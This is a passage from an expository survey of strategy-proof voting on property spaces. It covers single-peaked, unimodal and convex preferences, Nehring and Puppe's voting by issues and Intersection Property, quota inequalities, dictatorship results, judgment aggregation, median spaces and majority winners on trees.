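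Savaglio and Vannucci consider unimodality the more natural condition on spaces like the square, because a single-peaked preference there can have several local peaks. In the ranking above, satisfaction falls from 10 to 11 and then rises at 01. But the ties that unimodality requires are hard to defend when the digits represent separate decisions. Suppose the first digit stands for a pool and the second for a library, and a voter wants neither but minds the library more. Under unimodality, once the town has built the library, the voter must be indifferent to the pool. That makes sense if only the worst mistake counts, but not if each mistake makes the outcome worse for the voter.

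Savaglio and Vannucci prove that, for a class of spaces that includes the square, a tops-only rule is strategy-proof on the domain of all unimodal preferences exactly when it is strategy-proof on the domain of all single-peaked ones.

### Convex preferences from criteria

Richter and Rubinstein (2017), in *Convex Preferences*, define convexity using the same primitive orderings, or criteria, that generate convex hulls. A preference is convex if the following holds for all alternatives *a* and *b*: if, for each criterion, some alternative is at least as good as *a* and ranks no higher than *b* on that criterion, then *b* is at least as good as *a*.

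They present this as a way to persuade someone. Suppose a department judges job candidates by research, teaching and charm. To convince a colleague that b is better than a, one could point to a worse researcher than b, a worse teacher than b and a less charming candidate than b, all of whom the colleague already prefers to a.

Like unimodality, this definition requires every upper contour set to be convex. For a given a, the alternatives b that meet the condition form the hull, under these criteria, of a's upper contour set, and convexity requires them to be in that set already. The difference from unimodality is that a hull based on criteria may depend on three or more alternatives at once, like the one that places Canada between three other countries.

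When there are finitely many alternatives and the criteria have no ties, we can build every strict convex preference from the bottom up. We pick an alternative that is lowest on some criterion, rank it last, remove it, and repeat with the rest. On a line, with the left-to-right order and its reverse as criteria, this again gives the single-peaked rankings. In Euclidean space, with all linear orderings as criteria, continuous preferences are convex in this sense exactly when they are convex in the usual sense.

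The main theorem concerns *maxmin* utility:

U(x) = minₖ Uₖ(x),

where each Uₖ is a score that ranks the alternatives in the same way as criterion k. An alternative is thus as good as its worst score. Every preference of this form is convex. Suppose that for each criterion k there is a yₖ that ranks no higher than b on k and is at least as good as a. Then Uₖ(b) ≥ Uₖ(yₖ) ≥ U(yₖ) ≥ U(a) for every k, so U(b) ≥ U(a).

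Conversely, when there are finitely many alternatives, every strict convex preference has a maxmin representation. The proof uses the fact that each alternative x has a *critical* criterion, one on which everything better than x ranks higher than x. One can choose the scores so that x gets its lowest score on a critical criterion.

A voter on a line whose utility is minus the distance from 3 has the maxmin representation min(x − 3, 3 − x), in which one score rises from left to right and the other falls. On the square, let the first score be 3 without a pool and 2 with one, and the second be 3 without a library and 1 with one. The lower of the two scores is 3 for 00, 2 for 10, and 1 for both 01 and 11, which gives the first unimodal preference in the list above. If we add the scores instead, 11 drops below 01 and the preference is single-peaked but not unimodal. (The reversed criteria do not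 affect the minimum if all their scores are at least 3.)

*Differentiability of Preferences without Derivatives* (Richter, Rubinstein and Tóbiás, 2026) uses the same criteria to define differentiability. A criterion is a *gradient* at x if every alternative better than x ranks above x on it and every alternative that ranks below x on it is worse than x. A preference is differentiable if every alternative except the best ones has exactly one gradient.

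One of their examples looks for a social preference when the criteria are several single-peaked orderings of the real line. The orderings' peaks run from left to right, and for any given point, so do the points that each ordering ranks equal to it. With two orderings, every continuous differentiable social preference with at most one best point is single-peaked, and its peak lies between the two orderings' peaks or at one of them. With three or more, no continuous differentiable social preference has a unique best point.

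### Do real voters share an order?

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested how well people's rankings fit a common line. They used nine deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, spends a weekend discussing the subject in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. The participants ranked three to five alternatives on each of thirteen issues.

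For each issue, List and colleagues report the largest share of participants' rankings that any one left-to-right order makes single-peaked. With strict rankings of k alternatives, this share is at least 2^(k−1)/k!, because each ranking is single-peaked under 2^(k−1) of the k! possible orders. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) observes that with three alternatives, a ranking is single-peaked if it does not put the middle one last. Even random rankings would therefore fit a given order about two thirds of the time.

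| Issue | Alternatives | Minimum | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas electricity policies (six polls) | 4 | 33% | 37–64% | 50–69% |
| Texas electricity goals (one poll) | 4 | 33% | 44% | 58% |
| Texas electricity goals (two polls) | 5 | 13% | 24% | 33–36% |
| New Haven, sharing tax revenue | 4 | 33% | 52% | 80% |
| New Haven, airport service | 3 | 67% | 77% | 81% |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 67% | 83% | 78% |
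| British monarchy | 3 | 67% | 65% | 65% |

The British figures are below the minimum because that figure assumes strict rankings, and some participants reported ties.

List and colleagues chose the order for each issue afterwards to fit as many participants as possible, but it did not fit all of them on any of the thirteen issues. In one Texas poll, 37% of participants fit the best order before discussion, hardly more than if their rankings had been random. The best order also changed between the two questionnaires on eight of the issues. This is a problem for rules such as Moulin's medians, which need a fixed order before anyone votes.

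Discussion brought the rankings closer to a common order, by 10 percentage points on average. The gain averaged 14 points on the seven issues that had received the least public attention. On the three most prominent ones (the airport, the Australian head of state and the British monarchy), there was practically no change. Participants who knew more at the end gained 15 points on average, and the others gained 5.

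Agreement on first choices fell slightly on average, so growing agreement on what to choose does not seem to explain the result. List and colleagues suggest that participants instead came to agree on what the issue was about, which they call *meta-agreement*. In a debate about energy, for example, people may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner still but costs even more. They can then place the three in the same order while disagreeing about which is best.

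An experiment within the New Haven poll supports the view that discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and half discussed revenue sharing first. Each group made most or all of its gain on revenue sharing in the period when it discussed that issue. However, Rafiee Rad and Roy argue in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, partly from computer simulations, that the link from discussion to meta-agreement and single-peaked preferences needs qualification.

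A common order is still somewhat useful when only some voters fit it. In simulations by List and colleagues, a Condorcet winner was more likely to exist when more voters fit a common order. Under the median rule, if the order is fixed in advance, a voter whose own preference is single-peaked also never gains by misreporting it, even if other voters' preferences are not single-peaked.

Data from outside deliberative polls are less encouraging. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) knew of only one earlier study that measured how far real elections are from being single-peaked, and it found that most are far from it. Their collection of 7,582 "elections" is weak evidence about voters because it consists largely of sports results, music charts and rankings of cities, countries and universities.

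Researchers have more recently tried to recover the order from simpler ballots. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) uses ballots on which voters only mark the candidates they approve of. These ballots fit an order perfectly if each voter's approved candidates are consecutive in it. Since real ballots rarely fit perfectly, the paper compares several rules for choosing the best order and applies them to French election surveys and the votes of US Supreme Court justices.

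All these studies test whether preferences are single-peaked on a line, and preferences that fit a line poorly may still be single-peaked under another betweenness relation. The Texas participants ranked goals such as low cost, environmental quality and job creation, which List and colleagues thought hard to place on a single dimension. Voters who weigh several such goals separately may fit no common left-to-right order, even if each has separable preferences on a cube.

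## Strategy-proof rules as separate votes on properties

We can restate Moulin's median rules as a series of yes-or-no votes, one on each cut of the scale. In the committee with peaks 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9, three of the five members have a peak of 3 or more, so a majority supports "3 or more". Only two have a peak of 4 or more, so a majority opposes "4 or more". The only number that fits both results is the median, 3.

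Fixed ballots change how many votes each property needs to pass. With fixed ballots at 2, 4, 6 and 8, "4 or more" needs two votes and "5 or more" needs three. Each gets two votes, so only the first passes and the outcome is 4.

Nehring and Puppe show that on every rich single-peaked domain, strategy-proof rules decide each property by a separate vote, provided that every alternative can win. They call this *voting by issues*, where an issue is a property together with its negation.

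### Winning coalitions

The idea comes from Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*. Their voters choose a subset of K objects, such as the candidates for a club that can admit as many people as it likes. Each object has its own family of winning coalitions, and the group chooses an object if one of these coalitions supports it. Voting by issues does the same for properties:

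1. Each property H has a list of coalitions that win for it. If a coalition wins, so does any larger coalition that contains it.
2. A coalition wins for H exactly when the voters outside it do not win for the negation of H. Every issue therefore gets one and only one answer.
3. A voter counts as a supporter of H if their peak has H.
4. The outcome is the alternative that has every property whose supporters form a winning coalition.

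The lists may differ between properties. Suppose five residents vote on the pool, the library and the park. The pool needs three votes, the library needs two, and the park needs votes from resident 1 and at least one other resident. By step 2, "no park" wins if resident 1 opposes the park or if all the others do. If the peaks of residents 1 to 5 are 110, 100, 011, 001 and 000, the pool fails with two votes, the library passes with two, and the park fails because resident 1 opposes it. The outcome is 010, which is not the peak of any resident.

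At most one alternative can have all the winning properties, because any two alternatives differ in some property and only one side of that issue wins. But there may be none. Take three alternatives x, y and z with the vacuous betweenness, whose properties are "is x", "is not x" and so on. If three voters have three different peaks and each issue is decided by majority, then "is not x", "is not y" and "is not z" each win by two votes to one, which rules out all three alternatives. Nehring and Puppe call a structure of winning coalitions *consistent* if some alternative has all the winning properties whatever the voters' peaks.

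### Why nobody gains by lying

Consistent voting by issues is *monotone in properties*, meaning that if the outcome has property H and the votes change without H losing any supporters, the new outcome also has H. This follows from step 1, because adding supporters cannot turn a winning coalition into a losing one.

Monotonicity implies strategy-proofness. Suppose a voter with peak p gets x by voting honestly and would get y by lying. Let H be any property that p and y share. If the voter switches from the lie to the truth, H keeps all its supporters, because p has H. Since y has H, x must have it too, by monotonicity. Thus x has every property that p and y share, so x lies between p and y. A voter with single-peaked preferences therefore prefers x to y, unless they are the same.

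If a voter's lie changes the outcome, the honest outcome lies between the voter's peak and the new outcome. On the scale from 0 to 10, for example, the voter at 8 could move the median from 3 to 2 by reporting 0, and 3 lies between 8 and 2.

### Why no other rules work

For the converse, suppose first that a rule is tops-only but not monotone. Then there are two profiles such that every supporter of H in the first also supports it in the second, yet the outcome has H only in the first. We turn the first profile into the second one ballot at a time. At some step the outcome changes from an alternative x that has H to an alternative y that lacks it. The voter whose ballot changes at that step does not withdraw support from H, so either their new peak has H or their old peak lacks it.

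- If the new peak p has H, then p and x share a property that y lacks, so y does not lie between p and x. By the richness condition R2, some preference in the domain has peak p and ranks x above y. A voter with that preference gains by reporting the old peak.
- If the old peak p lacks H, then p and y share the negation of H, which x does not have. By R2, some preference with peak p ranks y above x, and a voter with that preference gains by reporting the new peak.

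A tops-only, strategy-proof rule on a rich domain is therefore monotone. If every alternative can win, the rule is also voting by issues. A coalition is winning for a property H if the outcome has H when exactly the coalition's members have peaks with H. Because the rule is monotone, nothing else about the peaks affects whether the outcome has H.

The remaining step, which is the hardest part of the proof, is to show that the rule must be tops-only. With two voters, we can fix voter 1's preference and look at the alternatives that voter 2 can bring about. Strategy-proofness implies that voter 2 always gets their favourite among these.

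Suppose two preferences of voter 1, ≻ and ≻′, have the same peak x, but voter 2 can obtain some neighbour y of x only when voter 1 reports ≻. R1 allows voter 2 to rank y first and x second. The outcome is then y if voter 1 reports ≻ and x if voter 1 reports ≻′, since voter 2 can always obtain x by also reporting x as the peak. If voter 1's true preference is ≻, voter 1 therefore gains by reporting ≻′. Nehring and Puppe extend this argument one neighbour at a time to alternatives further from x, and then by induction to any number of voters.

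On a rich single-peaked domain, the strategy-proof rules under which every alternative can win are exactly the consistent forms of voting by issues (their Theorem 2).

The theorem depends only on the property space, so all rich domains on the same space permit the same rules of this kind. On the scale from 0 to 10, cutting the domain from all 1,024 single-peaked rankings to the 20 in the smallest rich domain makes no additional rule strategy-proof among those that let every alternative win.

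### Critical families and the Intersection Property

Theorem 2 does not tell us which structures are consistent. To find out, we need to know which properties exclude each other. A *critical family* is a set of properties that cannot all hold together, though they can once any one of them is dropped. Every property forms a critical family with its negation, and Nehring and Puppe call these pairs trivial. The others depend on the space:

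- On the cube, there are no others, because every combination of answers is possible.
- On a line, they are the pairs "j or more" and "k or less" with k smaller than j.
- With three alternatives and the vacuous betweenness, they are the pairs such as "is x" and "is y", and the triple "is not x", "is not y", "is not z".

Each critical family expresses a logical implication. The triple, for example, means that an alternative different from x and y must be z.

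A structure of winning coalitions satisfies the *Intersection Property* if, for every critical family and every choice of one winning coalition for each property in the family, some voter belongs to all the chosen coalitions. This condition is equivalent to consistency, and the proof takes only a few lines.

The Intersection Property ensures that the winning properties never contradict each other. Suppose they did at some profile. Then some of them would form a critical family, a set of properties that contradict each other but no longer do if any one is removed. The supporters of each property in the family form a winning coalition, so by the Intersection Property some voter belongs to all of these coalitions. That voter's peak would have every property in the family, which is impossible.

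If the Intersection Property fails, then some critical family has winning coalitions, one for each property, with no common member. Every voter is therefore missing from at least one of them. We can give each voter a peak that has all the properties in the family except one whose coalition they are missing from. Such a peak exists because the family is critical. Each coalition then supports its own property, so all the properties win, even though no alternative has all of them.

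Together with Theorem 2, this gives Theorem 3: on a rich single-peaked domain, a rule is strategy-proof and lets every alternative win if and only if it is voting by issues and satisfies the Intersection Property.

On a line, the condition means that any coalition that wins for "5 or more" must also win for "4 or more". If "5 or more" needed two votes and "4 or more" needed three, our committee, which gives each two votes, would pass the first and reject the second. On the cube, step 2 already guarantees the Intersection Property, so any choice of winning coalitions works, and Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou did not need such a condition.

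### Quotas

If the rule is anonymous, only the number of supporters matters. Let m(H) be the smallest number of votes with which H wins. The Intersection Property then becomes a set of inequalities. For every property H,

m(H) + m(not H) = n + 1,

and for every critical family,

the sum of n − m(H) over its members is less than n.

The second condition follows from counting the voters left out of each coalition. A smallest winning coalition for H leaves out n − m(H) voters. If these numbers add up to n or more, we can choose the coalitions so that every voter is missing from at least one, and the Intersection Property fails. If they add up to less than n, at least one voter belongs to all the coalitions.

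It is often easier to work with quotas expressed as fractions. Let H win if more than a fraction q(H) of the voters support it, with a quota of 1 meaning unanimity. The quotas of a property and its negation add up to 1, and for every critical family,

the sum of 1 − q(H) over its members is at most 1.

Nehring and Puppe also require that q(H) times n not be a whole number strictly between 0 and n, so that no issue can end in a tie. Majority voting on an issue therefore needs an odd number of voters.

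These inequalities show at once that no anonymous rule is both strategy-proof and able to choose any of three alternatives when voters may have any ranking. Let a, b and c be the quotas for "is x", "is y" and "is z". The pair "is x" and "is y" requires (1 − a) + (1 − b) ≤ 1, so a + b ≥ 1. Similarly, a + c ≥ 1 and b + c ≥ 1. Adding the three inequalities and dividing by two gives

a + b + c ≥ 3/2.

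The quotas for "is not x", "is not y" and "is not z" are 1 − a, 1 − b and 1 − c. Since these three properties form a critical family,

a + b + c ≤ 1.

With three alternatives, no quotas are both high enough to stop two from winning together and low enough to stop all three from losing. By the same calculation, the quotas for m alternatives must sum to at least m/2 and at most 1, which is possible only when m is 2.

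### Admitting at least one of three candidates

The inequalities do have a solution when, for example, a club must admit at least one of the candidates A, B and C. The alternatives are the seven corners of the cube other than 000. The only nontrivial critical family consists of "not A", "not B" and "not C", so the three quotas for admission must add up to at most 1. If the club treats all candidates alike, the highest possible quota is 1/3.

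With five voters, a candidate needs more than 5/3 votes to be admitted, so two are enough. Rejecting a candidate takes at least four votes against. Suppose two voters want only A, two want only B and one wants only C.

| Candidate | Votes for | Votes against | Majority rule | Quota of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | rejected | admitted |
| B | 2 | 3 | rejected | admitted |
| C | 1 | 4 | rejected | rejected |

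Majority rule rejects everyone, which the club is not allowed to do. A quota of 1/3 prevents this. If the club rejected all three candidates under that quota, each would have at most one vote, for a total of at most three. But each of the five voters must name at least one candidate, so there are at least five votes.

The candidates can have different thresholds. With five voters, the inequalities allow any three thresholds that add up to at most 7. The club could require three votes for A and two for each of the others, or all five votes for A and one for each of the others.

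Nehring and Puppe generalize the example to K applicants of whom at least k must be admitted. A common quota of 1/(K − k + 1) then works. But if the club must admit at least one of three applicants and cannot admit all of them, only dictatorships remain. The same holds for more than three applicants whenever the minimum is above zero and the maximum is below the total.

Other constraints allow some strategy-proof rules but bias them toward certain outcomes. In another of their examples, A and B are relatives, and the employer may hire at most one of them but must hire at least one of A, B and C. The first constraint requires the quotas for A and B to add up to at least 1, and the second requires all three quotas to add up to at most 1. The quota for C must therefore be 0, so C is hired whenever at least one voter supports hiring C.

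Another example is a regulation that at least as many women as men be hired. With two women and one man among the applicants, the critical family is "hire the man, reject the first woman, reject the second woman". The man's quota must then be at least the sum of the women's quotas. If each woman needs a majority, the man needs a unanimous vote. The regulation excludes only hiring the man alone, but a strategy-proof rule that complies with it favours the women at every profile.

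### Gated sets and dictatorship

The quota inequalities exclude anonymous rules on the unrestricted domain, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem excludes all rules except dictatorships. To derive the full theorem, Nehring and Puppe look at what a single voter can achieve.

A voter's *options* are the outcomes they can bring about when everyone else's ballots are fixed. In the committee on the scale from 0 to 10, the voter at 8 faces ballots of 1, 2, 3 and 9, and can make the median only 2 or 3. In the club, a voter who wants only A faces one ballot for A, two for B and one for C. B gets in regardless, and the voter decides whether A and C do, so the voter has four options.

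The options always form a *gated* set. A set Y is gated if, for every alternative x, some member of Y lies between x and every member of Y. This member is called the gate of Y to x. If the voter's peak is x, the gate is the outcome of reporting x, because this honest outcome lies between x and any outcome the voter could get by lying. The gate is 3 for the voter at 8, and the admission of A and B for the voter who wants only A.

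Single alternatives and the whole set are always gated. Under the vacuous betweenness, where only a and b themselves lie between a and b, no other sets are gated. If x is outside Y, its gate must be a member of Y that lies between x and every member of Y. The gate cannot be x, so it must equal every member of Y, which means Y has only one member.

If only the whole set and single alternatives are gated, each voter at each profile can bring about either every alternative or just one. Voters therefore can't share power, because if different voters controlled different properties, or if some property needed the agreement of two voters, then at some profile one voter could decide one issue but not another. That voter would have more than one option but not all of them. Nehring and Puppe conclude that in this case, if there are at least three alternatives, every strategy-proof rule that lets every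 alternative win is dictatorial. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is the special case in which the betweenness is vacuous.

The result also covers domains that look much more promising, such as the town budget for roads, schools and parks, where extra spending on a service is worth less and less. Only dictatorships are strategy-proof there if every budget must be able to win, even though many budgets lie between others and economists often restrict preferences in this way. Nehring and Puppe show that anonymous strategy-proof rules exist if every voter instead values each unit spent on roads equally, while the value of extra spending on schools and parks still falls.

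They also found the exact condition for dictatorship, using chains of implications. A property H *conditionally entails* G if some critical family contains both H and the negation of G, and these two properties are different. Given the other properties in the family, H forces G. By the Intersection Property, every coalition that wins for H overlaps every coalition that wins for the negation of G, so every coalition that wins for H also wins for G. If such chains lead from every property to every other, the space is *totally blocked*, and the same coalitions win for all properties.

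Total blockedness implies dictatorship. In a totally blocked space, the same coalitions win for every property and its negation, so if a coalition does not win, the voters outside it do. The space also has a critical family with at least three members, so any three winning coalitions have a voter in common. Suppose two coalitions win but their overlap does not. Then the voters outside the overlap win, but these three winning coalitions have no common member, which is a contradiction. The overlap of any two winning coalitions therefore wins, and so does the overlap of all of them. This last overlap cannot contain two voters, because either one of them alone or everyone except that voter is a winning coalition, and neither contains both. It therefore contains a single voter, who is the dictator.

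Nehring and Puppe also prove the converse: a space that is not totally blocked has at least one non-dictatorial rule. The 6-cycle is totally blocked, as is every other cycle except the four-point one, the square. The club's seven alternatives are not totally blocked. "Not A" conditionally entails "B", because B must get in if C is also rejected, but no chain starts from "A", since it belongs to no nontrivial critical family.

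A non-dictatorial rule can still be close to a dictatorship. In one example, all voters agree that a Democrat stands between a Republican on one side and both a Socialist and a Green on the other, but they don't agree on how to order the Socialist and the Green. One possible rule elects the Republican if voter 1 and, say, at least half of the other voters have the Republican as their peak. Otherwise, voter 1 chooses among the remaining three candidates. If a Libertarian and a religious fundamentalist, also with no agreed order between them, join the race to the right of the Republican, only dictatorships are left.

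### From committees to constraints

Voting by committees involved no critical families, since every set of objects was possible. *Voting under constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1997) allowed some combinations to be infeasible. It showed that strategy-proof rules must still generalize the median voter principle and must also satisfy a condition it called the "intersection property". *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) extended the condition to alternatives that form a region of a Euclidean space.

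Nehring and Puppe credit the 1997 paper as the starting point of their research. That paper takes a grid as given and marks some of its points as feasible. Nehring and Puppe instead start from any finite set of alternatives and look for properties that fit the voters' preferences. They also cover every rich domain, whereas the 1997 paper assumes that voters can have any single-peaked preference with a feasible peak.

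Their version of the Intersection Property is simpler because it applies only to minimal contradictions. The quota inequalities and the test for dictatorship both come from this simplification. The earlier condition gives the right answer for a particular rule, but it is harder to use to determine which spaces have any good rules.

Both approaches assume that each voter's ideal is feasible. Barberà, Massó and Neme later criticized this assumption in their own work as strong and not always realistic. *Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) gives an example in which a voter whose ideal is infeasible gains by voting dishonestly. Three voters may choose x, y or neither, but not both, and each object needs a unanimous vote. Voters 2 and 3 want only y. Voter 1 would most like both objects, then x alone, then y alone, then neither. If voter 1 votes honestly for x,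 the best feasible choice, neither object is chosen. If voter 1 votes for y instead, y is chosen, which voter 1 prefers to neither.

The proof of strategy-proofness does not apply here because voter 1's preference is not single-peaked on the feasible alternatives. The alternatives "x alone" and "y alone" have no property in common, so "neither" lies between them. A voter with single-peaked preferences and peak x would have to rank "neither" above y, but voter 1 does not, because y is good in itself and x is unattainable.

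Barberà and colleagues find that when some combinations are infeasible, and voters may have any separable preference over all combinations, including the infeasible ones, nearly every non-dictatorial rule is manipulable. If preferences must be additive, considerably more rules can be strategy-proof, depending on which combinations are feasible. This is surprising because the same rules are strategy-proof for both kinds of preferences when every combination is feasible.

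### Judgment aggregation

The same mathematics describes groups that must agree on beliefs instead of choosing among options. *Judgment aggregation* studies how to combine people's yes-or-no judgments on logically linked propositions. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) traces the field to Kornhauser and Sager's "doctrinal paradox", which concerns courts.

Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable. The defendant is liable exactly when the contract was valid and the defendant broke it.

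| | Valid? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each judge's answers are consistent. In property-space terms, the alternatives are the four consistent sets of answers, and "valid", "broken" and "not liable" form a critical family. Nehring and Puppe (2010) make this translation explicit in *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, where an issue is a proposition together with its negation and an alternative is a complete and consistent set of judgments.

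The quota inequalities show which anonymous rules the court could use. Let v, b and l be the quotas for "valid", "broken" and "liable".

- "Valid", "broken" and "not liable" cannot all hold, so (1 − v) + (1 − b) + l ≤ 1, or l ≤ v + b − 1.
- "Liable" and "not valid" cannot both hold, so l ≥ v.
- "Liable" and "not broken" cannot both hold, so l ≥ b.

The first two conditions imply that b is at least 1, and the first and third imply the same for v. All three quotas must therefore equal 1, so the court can accept each proposition only if all the judges do.

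Nehring and Puppe show that voting by issues with the Intersection Property covers all methods that decide each proposition separately, respect unanimity, and never reject a proposition because it gained support. These are the same rules as in Theorem 3, but deciding each proposition separately is an assumption in judgment aggregation, whereas in voting theory it follows from strategy-proofness if voters have single-peaked preferences. A judge with single-peaked preferences wants the court to agree with them on every proposition. A judge who cares most about the liability verdict may not have such preferences, and might misreport their view on the contract to influence the verdict.

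The alternatives can also be rankings of candidates, with properties such as "a is above b". The properties "a above b", "b above c" and "c above a" then form a critical family, and a Condorcet cycle is the contradiction that results when all three win. With three candidates, the reverse cycle is the only other impossible combination of answers, so the six rankings form a cube with two opposite corners missing, like the 6-cycle. Since the 6-cycle is totally blocked, only a dictatorship can decide each pairwise comparison separately, respect unanimity and never turn a win into a loss when support grows. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for combining individual rankings into a group ranking.

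Arrow did not need the assumption about the direction of the response, and later work on judgment aggregation also dropped it. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* describes a much-cited theorem that gives the exact conditions under which only dictatorships remain without this assumption, and credits Nehring and Puppe's 2002 manuscript as the basis for the theorem. In *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, Kretz and Puppe (2025) apply the framework to choices from menus, where each issue is whether an alternative may be chosen from a given menu. They find that whether Arrow's impossibility reappears depends heavily on how consistent the choices must be across menus.

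The answer also depends on which properties the group votes on. Nehring and Puppe consider rankings that may contain ties. If the group votes on whether a is at least as good as b for each pair of alternatives, only dictatorships are possible. But one can also describe such a ranking by its *lower contour sets*, each containing every alternative ranked no higher than a given one. If the group instead votes on whether each set of alternatives is a lower contour set, majority voting among an odd number of people never produces a contradiction. Nehring and Puppe leave it to the reader to judge whether this solves Arrow's problem. The drawback is that voters no longer decide whether a is better than b by comparing a and b.

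## Median spaces and majority voting on properties

Majority voting on properties can give contradictory answers in the court, in the club that must admit someone and on the 6-cycle, but never on a line or on the cube. To find out which other spaces rule out contradictions, consider three voters with peaks x, y and z, and suppose that majority voting on every property produces an alternative m. Any property that x and y share gets at least two of the three votes, so m has it. By the definition of betweenness in a property space, m lies between x and y. For the same reason, m lies between x and z and between y and z.

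A *median* of three alternatives x, y and z is an alternative that lies between each pair of them. Three alternatives have at most one median, because it must have every property that at least two of them have and lack every property that at least two of them lack, and no two alternatives have all the same properties. In *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I*, Nehring and Puppe call a property space a *median space* if every three alternatives have a median.

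On a line, the median of three alternatives is the middle one. On a tree, it is the one point that lies on all three paths between them. On the cube, each digit of the median is the digit that at least two of the three alternatives share, so the median of 110, 100 and 011 is 110. On the 6-cycle, the points 1, 3 and 5 have the codes 100, 111 and 001. Their majority digits are 101, one of the two cube corners missing from the cycle, so these points have no median.

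### Three equivalent conditions

Nehring and Puppe prove that the following conditions on a property space are equivalent:

1. Every critical family is a pair.
2. Any three alternatives have a median.
3. Every interval is gated.

Majority voting among an odd number of voters never produces contradictions exactly when these conditions hold. With a quota of 1/2 for every property, the quota inequality for a critical family with k members is k/2 ≤ 1, so k is at most 2.

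The proof shows that each of the three conditions implies the next, in a cycle. Suppose first that every critical family is a pair, and take an interval [x, y] and an alternative z. Let L be the set of properties that at least two of x, y and z have. For any two properties in L, at least one of x, y and z has both, so no two properties in L exclude each other. Since every critical family is a pair, some alternative m has every property in L. This m lies in [x, y], and it is the gate of [x, y] to z. To see why, let w be any member of [x, y], and let H be a property that w and z share. If x and y both lacked H, w would lack it too, so at least one of them has H. Since z also has H, H is in L, and m has it. Hence m lies between z and w.

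If every interval is gated, then any three points x, y and z have a median, because the gate of z in [x, y] lies between each pair of them.

Finally, suppose that some critical family has at least three members. Call two of them G and H, and let A be the set of alternatives that have all the other properties in the family. Since the family is critical, we can choose x that has G and H, y in A that has H, and z in A that has G. A median of these three would have G, because x and z do, and H, because x and y do. It would also be in A, because y and z are. But no alternative in A has both G and H, so x, y and z have no median.

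### Neutral rules and minority vetoes

Nehring and Puppe apply neutrality only to profiles with at most two different rankings. For voting by issues, neutrality then means that the same coalitions win for every property. They consider neutral, non-dictatorial and strategy-proof rules on a rich single-peaked domain under which every alternative can win. They show that such a rule exists if and only if the space is a median space and there are at least three voters.

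The proof that medians are necessary uses a voter's options, meaning the outcomes the voter can bring about when all other ballots are fixed. Suppose a neutral rule has no dictator, and W is a winning coalition that would no longer win if any member left. One member of W, voter i, can cast any ballot, while the rest of W votes for x and everyone outside W votes for z.

If voter i reports some y between x and z, the outcome is y. Every property of y belongs to x or z. If x has the property, all of W supports it, so it wins. If z has it, its supporters include voter i and everyone outside W, and they win because the rest of W is not a winning coalition. Voter i cannot achieve any outcome outside [x, z], since everyone else supports the properties that x and z share. Voter i's options are therefore exactly [x, z]. A voter's options always form a gated set, so every interval is gated.

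Majority voting is the only rule that is both neutral and anonymous, and it requires an odd number of voters. A committee of four whose chair breaks ties is neutral but not anonymous.

Outside median spaces, an anonymous strategy-proof rule that lets every alternative win must have a quota of at least 2/3 for some property. This is because some critical family has three or more members, and the numbers 1 − q(H) for its members add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/3. In the club that must admit someone, the quota for rejection must be at least 2/3 for at least one candidate.

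Groups sometimes want to treat alternatives differently, and constitutions, for instance, are often deliberately hard to change. A *minority veto rule* keeps a status quo x whenever a large enough minority, such as more than 40% of voters, has x as its peak. On a median space, such a rule can give every property of x a quota of 40% and every other property 60%. Two properties that exclude each other cannot both belong to x, so their quotas add up to at least 100% and no contradiction arises.

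Nehring and Puppe prove that only median spaces have a minority veto rule for every possible status quo. The club has no such rule for "admit A alone". The quotas for rejecting B and rejecting C would both have to be below 1/2, so the quotas for admitting them would add up to more than 1, but all three admission quotas together can add up to at most 1. However, if A needs only one vote and B and C each need a majority, a majority of voters can always secure "A alone".

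Some spaces that are not median spaces still contain a few *median points*, alternatives that have a median with any two others. *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II* (Nehring and Puppe, 2005) shows that anonymous strategy-proof rules exist for every number of voters exactly when the space has at least one median point. That point can then serve as a status quo that wins whenever even one voter wants it. With two voters, every such rule chooses the median of their peaks and a median point, which acts as the ballot of one of Moulin's phantoms. The club has four median points, the outcomes that admit two or three candidates, while the 6-cycle has none.

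### Trees

Economists had studied several median spaces separately before anyone applied the general concept to strategy-proofness. Demange (1982) found that certain preferences on trees guarantee a majority winner, even though majority voting can still cycle among the other alternatives.

Trees suit the problem of placing facilities on a road network without loops. They also suit politics when parties at the extremes have no clear left-to-right order. Elkind and colleagues note that it may be hard to say whether a party focused on the environment is further left than one focused on women's rights. On a tree, the two can be separate branches, and voters can rank them in either order.

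Single-peakedness on a star can allow many more rankings than single-peakedness on a line. In a star, one central alternative is a neighbour of all the others, and a ranking is single-peaked exactly when it puts the centre first or second. With eight alternatives, 10,080 rankings are single-peaked on a given star, compared with 128 on a given line.

Demange proves that an odd number of voters always has a Condorcet winner by drawing an arrow along each edge of the tree, from the majority winner between its two ends to the loser. A tree has no cycles, so some alternative c has only outgoing arrows and beats all its neighbours. For any alternative d further away, let x be the neighbour of c on the path to d. A majority prefers c to x. Along a path, a single-peaked voter's satisfaction cannot fall and then rise again, so everyone in this majority also prefers c to d.

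Even when there is a Condorcet winner, majority voting may cycle among the other alternatives. If three voters all rank the centre of a star first, and then rank three other alternatives a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, the centre wins but the others form a Condorcet cycle. Demange showed that every tree except a line allows such cycles. She also showed that if we add any other ranking to those that are single-peaked on a given tree, some profile has no Condorcet winner.

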